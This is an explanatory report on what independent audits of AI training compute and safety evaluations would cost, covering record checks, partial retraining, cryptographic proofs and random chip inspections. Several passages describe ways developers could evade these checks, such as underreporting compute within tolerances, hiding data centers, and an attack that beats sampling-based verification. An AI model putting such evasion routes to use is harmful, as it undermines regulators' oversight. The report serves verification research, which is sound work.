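# What it would cost to verify AI training compute and safety evaluations through independent audits

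## What is checked in an AI audit, and which costs count?

An AI audit is a check on an AI developer's claims by a party that the developer does not control, with access to information that the public cannot see. For the largest systems, the most important claims are about how much computation was used to train a model and what its safety tests found. Laws and proposed international agreements attach duties to both. The cost of checking these claims independently depends on what the auditor checks, how far the auditor trusts the developer and, more than one might expect, whose expenses are counted.

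### Training runs, chips and the compute threshold

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, computers feed the model data and gradually adjust the parameters until its output improves. One complete training process is called a training run. The largest runs use thousands of AI chips for months. These chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers or cloud companies wire the chips together into clusters. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power and cooling.

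Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure a total, like the kilometers on an odometer, not a speed. One Nvidia A100, a chip now several years old, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP (our calculation). In real runs, chips operate well below their rated speed. If we assume 40 percent of that speed, the same run takes about 13 weeks.

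A safety evaluation tests the model itself, to find out whether it has dangerous abilities or tendencies and whether its protections hold. Testers may ask it how to build a biological weapon, set it to break into a simulated computer network, or try to talk it out of refusing harmful requests. Testing a large model usually takes far less computation than training it did, but it requires people who know what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

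The European Union's AI Act links safety evaluations to training compute. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer may contest that presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*. Otherwise the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of expecting to meet it, and give the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An auditor of training compute would start from such a declaration. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act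 but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and Heim and Koessler defend it on practical grounds. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Small firms, which cannot afford large runs, mostly stay below the compute threshold without asking for an exemption. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds in *Verification of Frontier AI* that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips are physical objects that someone can count. The chips are housed in large buildings that draw a lot of power, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

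The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that compute is a poor guide to risk and that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede that better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute every year, and that some models above a threshold will turn out to be harmless. They would therefore use the threshold only as a first filter, to select which developers must undergo closer examination, and would base the choice of precautions on the evaluations.

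People disagree about which operations an auditor should count. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the large cases they knew of. Those shares date from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on the later stages of training, and are probably too low now. The dispute matters most near the threshold, where a ten percent discrepancy can decide whether the Act's duties apply at all, so a rough, cheap check is not enough. Far above the threshold it hardly matters, since the same duties apply to a model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as to one at 4 × 10²⁵.

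### Four checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, gives the most useful breakdown of the problem. It adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to separate declared uses of large-scale compute (thousands of high-end chips over several months) from undeclared ones. If every declared use follows the rules and there are no undeclared uses, all large-scale use follows the rules.

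A developer can describe a declared run falsely, or describe it truthfully even though the run broke a rule. It can also run an undeclared job, either on chips that the verifier (whoever does the checking) already knows about or on hidden chips. For pricing, it is easier to divide the verification work slightly differently, into four checks.

An audit can check whether a declared training run used the stated amount of compute. The verifier has the developer's figure and a description of how the developer arrived at it, and looks for evidence that the run took place as described.

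An audit can also check whether any large run went undeclared. The verifier has no document to test, so it has to account for the time of all the known chips and then look for clusters that nobody mentioned. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip some of this work if the claim is narrow. Showing that one particular model went through one particular run takes much less checking than showing that a developer or country did nothing else.

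A third check is whether the safety evaluation results are authentic and sound. They are authentic if the developer ran the tests on the model it names and got the scores it reports, and sound if the tests measure the danger they are supposed to measure. A developer can report authentic scores from a test that was too easy, or from a model whose dangerous capabilities nobody had tried hard to draw out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. Auditors can settle authenticity by repeating a test, but they need expert judgment to assess soundness. Baker and colleagues treat the design of good tests as a separate unsolved problem, outside their scope.

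The last check is whether the developer follows its own safety practices on who has access to the model, who can stop a release, and what happens after an incident. Baker and colleagues mostly leave this out of their scheme, which deals with models, data and code. Brundage and colleagues consider it central and want auditors to examine the whole organization against its published policies, the law and good industry practice. They argue that a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it, which a test of the released product would miss.

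The checks guard against different ways of cheating, so spending more on one does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose a verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a false compute figure but only a 20 percent chance of catching a hidden data center (both numbers are invented). A developer determined to cheat will hide a data center, so the overall chance of detection is about 20 percent, however much more the verifier spends on checking compute figures. Baker and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and add that it holds only if the cheater is free to choose between methods. A hidden data center may be so expensive that some developers would risk a false declaration instead.

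### A willing company and a rival state

The cost of all four checks depends on how far the auditor can trust the company. Trust is highest when the company is under domestic law and has agreed to an audit or has to accept one. The auditor can then read its logs and bills, interview its engineers and see its secrets under a confidentiality agreement. The company may still distort the truth somewhat, but its records are hard to falsify consistently, employees can report it, and lying to a regulator can bring penalties.

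The case at the other end is a state that has signed an agreement with a rival and may intend to break it. Its companies' logs are weak evidence if the state can order the companies to forge them. Interviews are less reliable when the state can coach or threaten the people interviewed. The state's machines are suspect too, since someone may have altered the chips or the software that reports their activity. The verifier then has to repeat part of the computation on equipment that both sides trust, or attach measuring devices that both sides have taken apart and inspected. A domestic auditor might begin the search for undeclared runs with purchase records and cloud accounts, but here the verifier has to search the territory of a country that does not want it to succeed.

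Secrecy makes this harder. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, so no state will hand it to a rival for testing. The verifier may not want to show its test questions in advance, since a developer who knows them can prepare the model to pass. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a possible solution that combines special-purpose verification devices inside data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked and that can analyze confidential material without revealing it. They think this could work within a few years, given serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more guarded and reports no consensus that hardware useful for verification between states is technically feasible. Much of the equipment does not exist yet, so the costs of verification between states start with research.

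Most real audits will fall somewhere between taking a developer's word and assuming it will try to deceive. A company can be as determined to deceive as a state. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor takes on trust. They expect costs to rise with each level, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception.

### The ledger

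Both the verifier and the developer bear costs in an audit. Direct cost is what the verifier spends on staff, travel, computation and equipment. Burden cost is the cost to the developer of staff time, idle chips, extra security and delay.

The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who assess the effects of new laws, distinguishes the cost of complying with a rule from the cost of enforcing it. It calls both "direct costs", a broader use of the term than the one above. It also lists "hassle costs", such as needless waiting, and opportunity costs, the value of whatever a company would otherwise have done with the same resources. It tells officials to separate one-off costs from recurrent ones and to record who bears each.

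The distinction between one-off and recurring costs matters a lot in AI because audit findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers change their systems so often that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A verifier buys a secure computer once but has to pay staff to use it in each audit.

The party that pays a cost may not be the one that bears it. If a law requires the developer to pay the auditor's fee, the developer's costs rise and the verifier's fall, but the audit takes the same amount of work. An estimate that includes the fee in both parties' costs counts it twice. In a voluntary scheme, developers who agree to audits also bear costs that their less careful rivals avoid, which may put them at a competitive disadvantage.

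In *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990), the Congressional Budget Office divided the American costs of five arms control agreements into one-time and recurring costs. It also made two choices that anyone estimating the cost of AI audits will face. It counted the full economic cost of each task, roughly what a private firm would have charged the government, even where existing soldiers and aircraft would do the work and the budget would not grow by that amount. It also excluded expenses that would have arisen without the agreements, such as the destruction of chemical weapons that the United States already planned to destroy. Similarly, security spending that an AI developer would have needed anyway is not a cost of the audit.

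Published estimates usually cover only some of these costs. The European Commission says officials leave hassle costs out of most assessments because the category is poorly defined. The Congressional Budget Office could not analyze spy satellites in much detail because their costs were secret. In AI audits, the verifier's spending is the easiest cost to find out, and the developer's losses from delay are the hardest.

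### One audit, several prices

The table describes an invented developer that has trained a model on 10,000 chips. A verifier checks the declared compute, repeats some of the safety evaluations and spends several weeks in the developer's offices. All amounts are made up, and idle chips are valued at $2 per chip-hour.

| Entry | Who bears it | How often | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' time and travel | Verifier | Each audit | $300,000 |
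| Computation for repeated training steps and tests | Verifier | Each audit | $100,000 |
| Secure computers for confidential data | Verifier | Once | $2,000,000 |
| Staff who answer the auditors | Developer | Each audit | $400,000 |
| Secure room and access controls | Developer | Once | $500,000 |
| 10,000 chips idle for one day | Developer | Each audit | $480,000 |
| Release of the model one week late | Developer | Each audit | $5,000,000 |

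The cost of an audit depends on which costs are counted, even when the auditors do the same work. One more audit would add $400,000 to the agency's budget. With the secure computers included, the first audit costs the agency $2.4 million, or $600,000 if it spreads the purchase over ten audits. Recurring costs on both sides total $1.28 million, excluding the cost of a late release. A developer arguing against the scheme could count everything in the table and get $8.78 million for the first audit, about 22 times the $400,000 figure.

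The late release accounts for more than half of the largest total and is also the item most open to dispute. If customers buy a week later, the developer loses far less than $5 million. If the auditors work while the company is still running its own tests, there may be no delay. The idle day could also be avoided if the auditors can use hours when the chips are down for maintenance. But a developer competing closely with rivals might estimate the cost of a lost week at much more than $5 million, and an outsider would have trouble proving that estimate wrong.

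## What does it cost to check how much compute a declared training run used?

An auditor can recalculate a declared compute figure from the developer's records, repeat part of the training, or ask for a mathematical proof that the training happened as described. The cost ranges from a few weeks of staff time to about a thousand times the price of the training run. Most published cost figures cover only computation and come from models far smaller than those regulators worry about.

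### Recalculating the figure from records

Engineers calculate training compute in two ways, which draw on different records. They can multiply the number of chips by each chip's rated speed, the length of the run and the utilization (the share of the rated speed that the chips achieved). Or they can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and by six. They multiply by six because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

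Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, is an example of how the two can be used together. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-times formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a more detailed calculation. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each rated at close to 10¹⁵ operations per second. At an assumed 40 percent utilization, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (our calculation). If the bills showed the same chips running for 130 days, an auditor would want to know what they were used for during the other 63 days.

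Erben and colleagues wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and their study does not state the Commission's position. They recommend that developers report both estimates. To check them, an auditor would need utilization figures for the whole run, the chips' rated speed for the number format used, the parameter and token counts, and a description of each training phase. Averages would be enough for the chip data, because hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would make separate logs for every chip unwieldy.

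The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules, which would let developers substantially underreport their compute. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare 0.9 × 10²⁵, just below the EU threshold, and an auditor who knew the true total would see only a threefold gap.

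Near the threshold, the choice of average can determine whether a developer is over it. The study's main text combines the two estimates with a geometric mean, but its annex uses a harmonic mean. For estimates of 0.72 × 10²⁵ and 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.96 × 10²⁵, which is under it (our calculation).

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing data also show how many chips it had, for how long, and how they were connected. That gives an upper limit on the size of a run, since the developer may have used some of the time for other work. The check is weaker if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or if the developer splits a run between several cloud companies. About three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need help from other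 governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company for the data and submit them as evidence.

An auditor can also estimate compute from the electricity the run consumed or from the model's scores on standard tests. Each added estimate makes it harder for a developer to keep a false declaration consistent. None of them will expose a developer that carefully falsifies all its records, and Erben and colleagues accept that direct verification would require access to the hardware.

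These checks are cheap. Assuming three specialists spend four weeks on the records at $300 an hour, the verifier pays $144,000, or about 0.14 percent of a $100 million training bill. The developer has to assemble the records, but Erben and colleagues expect that any major developer already keeps careful accounts of something so expensive.

### What belongs in the total

An auditor and a developer can agree on every log entry and still disagree about which computation to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count everything a developer spends to produce the finished system. They worry most about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger "teacher" model. Rules that cover only the last training run would leave out the teacher's training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely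 quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that they say DeepSeek used as a teacher.

Erben and colleagues would count less. They include computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material useful only to that model.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a separate teacher model | Count | Leave out |
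| Generating reusable artificial training data | Count | Leave out, although the AI Act's preamble lists it |
| Abandoned experiments and discarded versions | Count | Leave out |
| Work done only to make the model safer | Leave out | Count if it changes the model |

They disagree about safety work. Casper and colleagues do not want a compute threshold to discourage developers from making a model safer. Erben and colleagues answer that safety training can also make a model more capable, and that the two effects are hard to separate.

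These choices can change the total by a factor of ten or more. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play because the moves were of little use to any other model. They also consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one. The total would be 10²⁶ FLOP if the rule added up all ten, or 10²⁵ if it counted only the largest. They prefer counting only the largest because it is simpler, but they admit that a developer might exploit this rule to hide compute.

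Every exemption adds to the auditor's work. Auditors can use chip logs to see how much computation took place but can learn little from them about its purpose, so the developer has to document what it wants to leave out. Casper and colleagues propose an itemized report in which the developer describes each activity, shows the calculation and justifies every estimate and exemption. To exempt safety work, the developer would have to show that it reduced risk without making the model more capable. Checking that claim takes an expert in model training, whereas an accountant could check the number of chip-hours.

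Casper and colleagues would also exempt free, publicly available models that a developer builds on, but they suggest still counting any that the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, resume training the next day and count only the second half.

To save effort, Erben and colleagues propose letting the developer certify that all the techniques it has not listed add up to less than 20 percent of the total compute. For a model declared at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however, the unlisted compute could be enough to put the true total above a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

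### Repeating part of the training

Records come from the developer, so a verifier who does not trust them has to check the computation itself. The verifier could rerun the whole training, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this regularly would need to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. The paper's method therefore repeats only samples of the training.

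The idea goes back to a 2021 proposal called proof-of-learning, which was meant to settle who owned a model. Choi and colleagues adapted it to show which data, and how much, went into the training. Their procedure works like this:

1. Before training, the developer feeds the dataset into a hash function, which turns it into a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. The code fixes the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. The developer then cannot secretly start from a model it has already trained.
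2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the parameters at that moment. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, the training settings and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the code, compares the starting parameters and data order with it, and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model under audit.
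5. For each segment, the verifier tests the checkpoints before and after it on a small sample of the data. A model predicts text better just after training on it, so the improvement should appear in the segment where the developer says it used that text. The verifier also looks for unusually large jumps in the parameters.
6. The verifier retrains any suspicious segments and a few random ones. It loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data in the declared order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

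Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They used four chips. They also tested published checkpoints of the Pythia models, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters. By the six-times formula, their GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The EU threshold is roughly 1.5 million times higher (our calculation). The work is best read as an early demonstration. Choi and colleagues call it an opening proposal and say they have no proof that it resists every attack.

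### Where the 1.3 percent comes from

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training run. The verifier tests 1 percent of the data in each segment on two checkpoints. It also tests two other samples of the same size on one checkpoint each, one from data the model never saw and one from the rest of the training data. Testing a model on a piece of text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so the four tests take 4 × 1 percent × 1/3, or about 1.3 percent, of the training computation.

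That is $1.3 million for a $100 million training bill and $13 million for a $1 billion bill. Both amounts assume that the bill covers only computation for the final run and that the verifier pays the same price for computation as the developer.

The 1.3 percent does not include retraining. In the GPT-2 experiment, retraining one of the 18 segments would have added 5.6 percent. If a verifier retrained 5 percent of a large run, the total would be about 6.3 percent, or $6.3 million on the smaller bill and $63 million on the larger one (our calculation).

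A compute audit almost has to include retraining, because a developer that understates its compute has probably trained on extra data that it did not declare, and the verifier cannot sample data it does not have. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding data to a single segment, either 50 percent more of the same kind of text or 5 percent computer code. Retraining the segment revealed both additions, which the sampling tests had missed. If a developer adds data throughout the run, retraining a few randomly chosen segments should catch it. A large addition in one place would show up as a jump in the parameters. Modest additions to a few segments would escape detection, but a developer could not hide a large amount of compute that way.

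The verifier also needs chips that can reproduce a segment, which for a very large model means renting or borrowing a substantial cluster. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead retrain a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the request until a segment was small enough to check on its own equipment. This lowers the verifier's direct cost and raises the developer's burden cost.

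Storage is a minor expense by comparison. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model is 0.81 terabytes, so a thousand checkpoints take up 810 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them costs the developer about $16,000 a month (our calculation). Storing the extra data needed to resume training could multiply that cost several times, but it would still be small compared with a $100 million bill.

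### When honest runs give different results

Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order in which a chip adds them affects the last digits. Different chips add in different orders, so a verifier who repeats a segment of training will get slightly different parameters from the developer's, even if both are honest. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences.

A developer can hide cheating within that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers defeated the original proof-of-learning scheme partly in this way. The scheme also had the verifier check the largest parameter changes, so attackers knew what to avoid. Zhao and colleagues select segments at random, prescribe the random numbers used in training, and propose arithmetic precise enough that the tolerance can be tiny. Higher precision slows training,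 however. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. A developer forced to go from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers could therefore need twice as long for the same run, which would cost far more than the audit.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) allow ordinary arithmetic and measure how much honest runs differ. Their scheme is for a company that pays a provider to fine-tune an open model and wants to know whether the provider did the work. They repeated honest training on ten types of chip and compared the gradients, which are the adjustments that training calculates for the model's parameters. They set the tolerance at three times the measured differences.

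In an OVIG audit, the provider first publishes a fingerprint of its checkpoints so it cannot change them later. A random draw then selects training intervals to check, and a committee of five repeats them and votes. In experiments, Su and colleagues caught every case of four kinds of shortcut, including skipping a tenth of the data in each step and secretly using less precise numbers. When they applied a tolerance measured in one setting to another, they wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest intervals.

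They also built an attack designed to evade the checks while pushing the model toward chosen wrong answers. It never succeeded against OVIG, but it succeeded 86 percent of the time against a test based on Choi and colleagues' sampling method. That test left out the retraining of segments, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method.

The cost figures come from a small case. Su and colleagues fine-tuned 24.9 million of the roughly 4 billion parameters in Qwen3-4B on a single graphics card, then used their measurements to model a run of one million steps. The table gives their results for checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps. We added the last column, which applies the same percentage to a much larger bill.

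| Share of intervals audited | Extra computation | Committee's cost | Deposit required from the provider | Same percentage of a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 | $3.1 million |
| 5% | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 | $14.3 million |
| 10% | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 | $28.4 million |
| 15% | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 | $42.4 million |

The extra computation exceeds the share audited partly because each of the five committee members repeats the same work. A regulator that trusted one auditor would need less computation. For a $1 billion run, the figures in the last column are ten times higher, reaching $143 million at a 5 percent audit rate. Nobody has shown that the percentages hold for the full training of a large model, where every parameter changes and the work is spread over thousands of chips.

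The spacing of the checkpoints affects the cost even more than the number of committee members does. With a checkpoint at every step and the same 5 percent audit rate, training and audit together would cost more than 16 times as much as training alone, because the committee would spend its time loading and authenticating files. Another option is to record how the original chips rounded their numbers, so that the verifier can reproduce the result exactly. Su and colleagues estimate that this takes 4.75 times as much extra computation as OVIG and more than 1,100 times the storage.

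### Fewer checks need larger penalties

The deposits in the table rise as audits get rarer. A provider loses its deposit if the committee catches it cheating. If the committee checks one interval in a hundred, a provider that cheats in a single interval will usually go undetected, so only the risk of a large loss will deter it. In Su and colleagues' example, raising the audit rate from 1 percent to 15 percent adds about $17 to the cost of the committee's work and cuts the required deposit by $2,255. By our calculation, their deposits are roughly $24 divided by the audit rate, plus the committee's cost.

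The same logic applies to a regulator's fines. If a developer would gain $100 million from a false declaration, it breaks even at a fine of $1.9 billion when the chance of getting caught is 5 percent, and at $100 million when the chance is 50 percent (our calculation). A regulator can therefore spend less on audits by threatening higher fines, but only up to the highest fine that the law allows and the developer can pay. If the developer is a state, a rival has no obvious way to collect a fine.

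When a provider tampers with many intervals of a training run, the chance of detection is often much higher than the audit rate. Su and colleagues model a run of 500 intervals, of which the committee checks 25, a 5 percent audit rate. A provider that tampers with one interval has a 5 percent chance of getting caught. If it tampers with 50, the chance is about 93 percent (our calculation, assuming the committee recognizes every bad interval it checks). Hiding a large part of a run's compute requires tampering with many intervals, so a low audit rate may be enough to detect it.

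False alarms limit how infrequent audits can be. If honest developers fail audits almost as often as cheats do, developers no longer gain by being honest, however large the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues reach a similar trade-off in theory. Their scheme aims to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat. The cost of checking, as a share of the training cost, shrinks as the developer makes more passes through the data, and it shrinks faster if the developer puts down a deposit about as large as its reward for the work. These results describe how the cost changes with the length of the run, so they do not give a dollar figure. The savings may also be smaller for large language models, which often go through most of their data only about once, unless the verifier divides that single pass into stages.

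When almost every developer is honest, a verifier can approve everything without checking and rarely be wrong. Zhao and colleagues add a separate procedure to keep verifiers checking. A public audit scheme would probably need to budget for someone to recheck a share of its auditors' work.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or actions, receives a score for each, and trains on the results. Developers use it heavily to improve models' reasoning, and it complicates nearly every method described so far.

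The six-times formula undercounts compute if the auditor applies it only to the text used for training. Suppose a model generates ten answers of equal length and is then trained on one of them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For each token the developer kept, the ten answers therefore take about 20 operations per parameter and training takes another six. The total is about 26, but the formula gives only six (our calculation). Counting chip-hours avoids this mistake because the chips run during both phases.

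Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. The protocol relies on a code calculated from the whole dataset before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model creates much of the data during training. A developer could save the generated answers and let the verifier repeat the training steps, but that would check only the smaller part of the computation in the example above. To check the rest, the verifier would have to generate some of the answers again. Comparing the two versions of an answer is harder than comparing two sets of parameters, because small rounding differences can lead the model to choose a different word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

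The problem is growing as this kind of training takes up a larger share of compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the share was about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a particular computation correctly without revealing the model or the data. The verifier does not have to trust the developer's records or repeat any training, and can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds. Almost all of the cost falls on the developer, who has to produce the proof.

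Proving a training step took about a thousand times as long as running it in results collected by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The results cover models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. Each step took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on a data-center chip, so proving a thousand steps would take between 34 and 69 hours (our calculation). Proving that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a single text of 2,048 tokens took close to 15 minutes.

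Proofs are slow for several reasons. AI chips are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long, which a chip has to handle in pieces. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result, not only the final one. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, those results total about 2.9 terabytes, so the software has to work through the model layer by layer to fit them on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The developer must then compute a cryptographic fingerprint of all these numbers, so that it cannot change them later, and move them in and out of memory several times.

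At a thousand times the cost of training, a proof of a $100 million run would cost $100 billion, and a proof of a $1 billion run would cost $1 trillion (our calculation). Proving only one step in a thousand would still cost about as much as the training. These multiples come from fine-tuning fairly small models, and full training of a large model would change far more parameters in each step. Better hardware and methods may lower the cost, but proofs would have to become about 20,000 times cheaper to match the cost of repeating 5 percent of the run (our calculation).

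Proofs solve the rounding problem, since calculations with whole numbers give the same result on every machine. But in the systems Xia and colleagues measured, the developer first has to convert the model's numbers into a simpler format, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one AI chips normally perform.

Another kind of proof takes less computation, but it shows only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations for a 512-token text took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how many steps the training took. The proof is therefore practical even for long runs, but it can't measure training compute, because a developer could have reached the same score with a short run or a very long one.

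## How many chip inspections would it take to catch a hidden training run?

Recalculation, re-execution and cryptographic proofs only check runs that the developer has declared. To catch an undeclared run, the verifier has to inspect the chips themselves. An estimated few hundred inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, provided that chipmakers first build the necessary logging software and the verifier has a complete register of chips. The verifier has to find unregistered chips some other way, and the cost of that search rises quickly as the sites get smaller.

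### Evidence on the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of random chip inspections. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. While a large model trains, each chip holds a piece of the model's parameters in its memory. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, copy that piece to storage at random moments, about once every ten days. Shavit calls each copy a weight snapshot. The firmware would also calculate a hash of the snapshot and keep the hash where the chip's owner cannot change it.

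The owner would have to keep a record of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. When an inspector finds a snapshot's hash on a chip, the owner has to produce the training record that leads to that snapshot. The verifier then uses a trusted cluster to check that the record is genuine, partly by repeating segments of the training. A snapshot can identify the run that produced it because it contains at least millions of values, and a different run would almost never produce the same ones.

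The verifier needs to find only one incriminating chip, because a genuine record shows how much compute the whole run used across all its chips. A developer hiding a run has to keep every chip that took part away from the inspectors, or forge a record that passes the checks. Refusing to explain a snapshot would count as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

At each inspection, the inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Chips could also report their hashes over a network, but an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Shavit hopes that such attacks usually leave visible damage. Inspectors could travel to the data center, or an owner that does not want them there could send the server to a neutral site.

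### The sampling equation

Shavit calculates how many chips the verifier has to inspect as follows:

s ≥ (Tₘ / T) · ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the detection probability the verifier wants.
- H is the compute threshold in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- C is the number of chips on the register, which may cover one owner or the whole world.
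- T is the length of the training run in days.
- Tₘ is the monitoring period in days. The verifier wants to catch the run within this time after it ends.
- f is the average number of snapshots that each chip saves per day.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

The fraction H / (a·T·C) is the share of all chips that the run needs. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, this chance is 95 percent. The product of the two is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence. The logarithms convert that into the number of chips the verifier must inspect to have probability p of finding at least one with such evidence. The factor Tₘ / T spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

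The equation becomes much simpler when the run uses only a small share of the chips. In that case ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, and T cancels out. With p = 0.9, f = 0.1 and Tₘ = 30, the number of inspections per year is 365 × 2.303 / 0.950 × a × C / H, or:

inspections per year ≈ 885 × (FLOP per chip per day) × (number of chips) / (FLOP of the run)

This simplification is ours, but it reproduces Shavit's results. It also shows that the size of the inspection program depends on how much computation all the chips could do relative to how much the hidden training run would use.

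In Shavit's main case, the world has 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100, and the hidden training run takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. A 90 percent chance of catching it would require inspecting about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had for nuclear sites. At an assumed $300,000 per inspector per year, including travel and overheads, the direct cost would be about $70 million a year.

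A developer gains little by stretching the run over more time. A year-long run needs only about 105 of the 10 million chips, and a month's 19,000 inspections have a 17 percent chance of finding one of them, but that chance rises to 90 percent over 12 months. A 30-day run needs about 1,270 chips, and inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding one in that month (our calculation). Shavit finds that a longer run raises the chance of evasion by less than 5 percent.

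Shavit also calculated the yearly inspections for models of different sizes, assuming ordinary H100s. The last three are projections of larger versions of Chinchilla.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
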